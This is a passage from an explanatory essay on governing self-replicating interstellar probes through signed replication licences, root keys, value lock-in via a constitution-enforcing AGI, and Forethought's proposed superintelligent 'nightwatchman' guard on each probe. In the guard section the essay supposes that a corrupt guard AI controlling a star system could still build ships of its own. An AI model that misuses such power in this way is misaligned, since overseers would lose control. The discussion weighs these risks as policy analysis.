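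A verifier doesn't need to be loyal, so the origin can enforce a simple rule, such as a limit of two copies, much further away than it could control a governor. But the origin appoints delegates so that someone near the probes can use judgement, and it has to rely on their loyalty, as it would on a governor's.

#### New rulers with the old key

The third premise is the weakest, because a root key would have to outlast many governments. A revolutionary government that seized enough key shares would control the expansion without building a ship, because the probes would accept its licences just as they had accepted those of the government it overthrew.

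Something else would therefore have to keep the key holder's values fixed. MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world could use AGI to do this:

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing that constitution as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce it, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
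4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

He compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The step also resembles checking a blueprint against its signed hash, and it has the same limitation, because even a perfect copy contains its authors' mistakes.

MacAskill lists other ways to make values permanent. Rulers might stop ageing, or design their successors to agree with them. People might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change a favourite belief. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson summarizes the reasoning as a claim that artificial minds will have stable values forever because they are immortal. Immortality alone wouldn't be enough, since someone who lives for 10,000 years has that long to change their mind. The argument works only if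 rulers are able and willing to prevent themselves from changing.

A government might be able to lock in its power in stages. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and imagines a world government that is secure for only ten years but uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure another 40. Ten such periods would cover 10,230 years if every round succeeded. A root key would help such a government by letting it refuse licences to any group that wanted to live differently elsewhere. Licensing could therefore remove competition from outsiders, which has been one of the main causes of political change.

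Origin control therefore makes lock-in easier for a government that already wants it, but it doesn't fix anyone's values by itself.

### Copying and conduct

The three premises also leave out what probes do after they arrive. A licence lets Probe 7 build Probe 7-1, but it doesn't stop Probe 7-1 from mining a moon that has life on it. Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that such probes could do harm as well as good, and that we must take responsibility for their actions. This duty is broader than controlling their numbers. An origin that signs a separate licence for each copy has arguably taken on more of this duty than one that launches unrestricted probes, because it could have refused each one.

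Before a probe received its next licence, the origin could require an inspector to sign a statement that the probe had followed the rules. But an inspector at another star would see mostly data the probe had selected, so a reliable inspector has to be near the probe.

Refusing the next licence also has no effect on a probe that doesn't need one. Suppose each probe builds two children and then wears out. Twenty generations after the first probe, the line will have produced 2,097,151 probes, and 1,048,576 of them, just over half, will belong to the last generation. If they have no stars left to visit, the origin can't influence them by withholding licences. (This is arithmetic, assuming that no probe fails.)

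### The case for control

The strongest argument for control is that a single star system could harm all the others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that governments on Earth keep order largely by punishing people after they break the law. Over interstellar distances, news of a crime and the response to it both take too long. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. Light takes 17 times as long to reach even the nearest star.

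If stars are easy to defend, most colonies could ignore a bad neighbour. Forethought gives three exceptions:

- A colony could race to seize as many resources as possible, wasting much of what it took on speeding up its probes.
- A colony could destroy everyone. In some theories, empty space is not in its lowest-energy state. If someone pushed one small region into a lower state, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached.
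- A colony could create suffering on an astronomical scale, and its neighbours might be unable to stop it.

Forethought calls such failures a "statistical inevitability" across billions of galaxies, even if each system is very unlikely to fail. It makes an exception for universal destruction, which physics may not allow. It cites Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that a technologically mature civilization could deliberately trigger the collapse of empty space.

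Suppose that Binder is right, and that each of the Galaxy's 10^11 star systems independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever trying it. On average, about 100 would try, so the overall risk would be very close to 25%. If the origin licensed only 1,000 systems, the chance that any of them would try would be about one in a million. A licence can therefore reduce this risk without controlling conduct, by limiting the number of places where something can go wrong.

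The calculation depends heavily on the chance that any one system attempts universal destruction, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in ten trillion, we would expect only 0.01 attempts in the whole Galaxy, and the case for restricting expansion would be much weaker. Still, the argument doesn't assume that colonies are usually dangerous, and no later punishment can make up for universal destruction.

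### A guard on every probe

Forethought's solution is to put an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, on every probe that leaves the solar system. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had mentioned the idea briefly in a supplement to its scenario *AI 2040*. Forethought calls this AI guard a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

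The nightwatchman would always be strong enough to overpower everyone else in its star system. It would watch the growth of industry and the creation of other superintelligences, and prevent a short list of prohibited acts. No probe could leave for another star without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. Forethought would let it enforce contracts between distant colonies and perhaps collect taxes, but otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves.

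| | Signature from home | Guard on board |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a decision 1,000 light-years away | 2,000 years on request | None |
| What it can prevent | Copying by probes with working verifiers | Copying, unlicensed shipbuilding and prohibited conduct |
| Surveillance needed | None, unless licences depend on inspection | Probably every large industrial facility |
| What the inhabitants must trust | The key holders and a simple verifier | A machine that can overpower all of them |

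A guard could stop a colony from secretly building ships without verifiers, which no signature can do. It could also carry out the local inspections that conditional licences need. But it would require more trust than a signature check, because a superintelligence with a monopoly on force is too complex for several independent teams to build and test, as they could a signature check. Forethought admits that perfect reliability is impossible today, and would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow list of rules.

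The nightwatchman doesn't remove the need for keys either. Forethought wants it to accept rule changes from "legitimate authorities" but doesn't explain how it would recognize them. A signature is the obvious method. Stealing the signing key might give a thief control of an overwhelming force at every star, whereas a stolen licensing key gives control only over copying.

The two methods may work better together. A probe could require both a licence from a signing station and a second signature from its guard confirming that it had passed inspection. The guard could then block copying but not authorize it alone. This protects only against limited faults, because a corrupt guard that controlled the whole system could still build ships of its own.

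#### One design or ten

If every nightwatchman had the same bug, every colony could fail together. Forethought suggests using several designs that enforce the same rules, but notes that each extra design is another chance for a fatal flaw.

Suppose each design has a 1% chance of such a flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every system is unprotected. With ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of the systems, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%, while the chance that all ten are flawed is negligible. Ten designs are therefore safer if the harm stays where it starts, but a single design is better if one unguarded system can destroy the universe. The same reasoning applies to verifiers. An unlicensed line of probes can spread, so a design even slightly weaker than the others could let one escape.

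Guards and verifiers also have to be on board the probes from the start. Forethought warns that a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a guard that arrives later. It therefore favours delaying the launch of capable probes until people have had time to choose the rules carefully, though slow probes or ones that can't replicate might leave earlier.

### Branches that act as one

Control from the origin could also bring benefits by letting a scattered civilization act as a single agent. Suppose one branch gets help from strangers and signs a promise to repay them. If all branches honour each other's signatures, the strangers can collect from whichever branch is closest. An attacker would also gain less by threatening one colony if all colonies shared a policy of refusing to give in. The licensing certificates could help, because two branches that had never met could use them to check that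 their authority came from the same root key.

However, signatures can't make anyone keep a promise. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to devote resources to "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl's mind. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks much like one running hedonium. If Andy cheats, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. A signature proves that Andy made the agreement, but only someone there can check what his computers are doing, which is another point in favour of local guards.

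To stay united over long distances, the branches of a civilization must also stay alike. They can update a common policy by exchanging messages, which works only if they remain fairly close together, or they can fix the policy in advance. A civilization spread across the Galaxy would have to rely mainly on fixed rules, which comes close to the lock-in that critics of central control fear.

### The case against

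#### Rule by the dead

Whether a probe can copy itself at a distant star may depend on decisions made by people who died thousands of years earlier and knew nothing about that star.

An old rule that stops an uncrewed probe from copying itself at an empty star oppresses nobody, but the rule is much more serious if a million people need permission from a government that no longer exists before they can send a probe to the next star. A defender could answer that constitutions on Earth also bind later generations, but living citizens can usually amend a constitution, while a distant colony may be able to change the root public key in its probes only by building new ones.

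Old rules may also prevent moral progress. MacAskill cites Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better theories replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work similarly. If so, a civilization that made all its descendants agree with it would lose an important way of correcting its mistakes.

#### Power in a few hands

Whoever decides which groups may expand also decides who gets the stars. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that an unequal division would affect much more than access to luxuries. A thousand galaxies contain about 1,000 times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep people alive for roughly 1,000 times as long.

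The essay also warns that people who expect the distribution of wealth to freeze at a certain moment have a reason to take reckless risks beforehand and to oppose safety measures that might slow them down. Creating a root key could be such a moment. Every faction would want a share of the key before the first launch, and the most impatient might try to launch before anyone had agreed on the rules.

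MacAskill expects a dictatorship to produce particularly bad outcomes. He thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also has no need to listen to opposing arguments. A single key holder is therefore a concern even if the first one is admirable, because a later one may have taken the key by force.

#### An expansion that stops with its origin

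If the civilization at home dies out without naming successors, probes that refuse to copy without a valid licence will stop copying, and the descendants who might have survived elsewhere will never exist. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to settle other stars as insurance against disaster on Earth.

The Galaxy might not stay empty, though. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization on Earth. Even if all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If these personal guesses are roughly right, the end of a licensed expansion would partly determine who settles the Galaxy as well as whether anyone does, which would be little comfort to people who care mainly about humanity's descendants.

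### Limits on the key holder

#### Several holders

Sharing the root key through threshold signatures can also prevent bad decisions, as long as the holders don't all think alike.

Suppose each of seven holders has a 10% chance of approving a reckless licence and a 10% chance of blocking a harmless one. If any one holder can sign, the chance that a reckless licence goes through is 52%. If all seven must sign, there is a 52% chance that they block a harmless one. If any four can sign, both risks fall to about 0.3%. (This is arithmetic, assuming independent judgements.)

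Alternatively, each holder could control licences for a different part of the sky. A tyrant who took over one holder would then get only a seventh of the stars, and the other regions could develop in their own ways. This limits lock-in better than a joint key, but gives little protection against harms that spread, because the most reckless holder could act alone. A joint key is therefore better if the main fear is universal destruction, and separate regions are better if the main fear is tyranny.

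#### A date when the requirement ends

The verifier could stop requiring licences after a certain time. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. Similarly, in the nightwatchman proposal, the guards could switch themselves off once every reachable star has settlers and cosmic expansion has carried the galaxies out of each other's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others, though nobody would be left to prevent suffering.

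Copying licences are harder to end safely, because if the requirement lapsed while many stars were still empty, every surviving probe could copy itself without limit. A probe whose clock ran fast would also be free to copy itself too early. A safer rule would end the origin's monopoly on issuing licences but keep the verifier. For example, after 10,000 years, probes could begin to accept licences from an authority chosen by the inhabitants of their own region.

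The key holder must not be able to postpone that date. A government that can extend its own power by signing a message will probably find a reason to do so, and this could lead to the escape velocity MacAskill describes. The designers would therefore have to fix the date in the blueprint and accept that nobody could postpone it, even for a good reason.

#### Rules for changing the rules

Forethought describes the difficulty with amendments. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change may prevent moral progress, but someone will find a way around rules that are too narrow or rewrite those that are too easy to change.

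A vote of everyone affected would take far too long. If the furthest colonies are 50,000 light-years away, the last ballots reach the origin after 100,000 years, and those colonies learn the result after 150,000. Counting voters is also difficult in a civilization that can copy itself. A reader's comment on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* warns that people could clone themselves to win a larger share of resources, and they could gain votes the same way. The essay's author replies that a person and their clones could count as one, but this becomes harder to justify after the clones have lived separately for a thousand years.

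Regional votes are more practical. A region could add its own restrictions but would need wider agreement to relax a shared one. Each new restriction should lapse after a fixed time unless the region votes for it again, so that restrictions don't accumulate until they block all copying.

#### Expansion in stages

The origin could also put off most of its decisions. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* suggests allocating only the stars within 1,000 light-years at first and leaving each further shell to a later process. At the local density of stars, the first region contains about 17 million, or roughly one in 6,000 of the Galaxy's total. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to reach the boundary, so people would have time to see how the first colonies turned out. A reader's comment on *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes a more cautious plan, which is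 to start inside the solar system, increase everyone's resources tenfold at a time and look for problems after each step.

A replication licence is well suited to this, since it already names the place where a probe may copy itself. But the boundary would need to hold for thousands of years, and a single unlicensed line of probes that crossed it could claim the stars everyone else had agreed to leave for later. The same essay points out a risk in letting people sell their shares. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled much of the economy. If colonies could sell their licences, a few buyers might gain control of them in the same way, so the essay's proposal to make shares in space non-transferable would be worth applying to licences too.

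#### Orders that no key can give

Finally, the designers can limit what any signature can authorize. A verifier could reject every licence for more than two copies, whoever signed it. It could also ignore any order to stop a probe from repairing itself or to cut off a colony's communications. A thief or a dictator with the whole root key would then have less power to abuse.

These limits would need to be few, because they are themselves a form of lock-in. A limit of two copies might be too low if probes failed more often than expected, and the origin couldn't raise it for probes that had already left.
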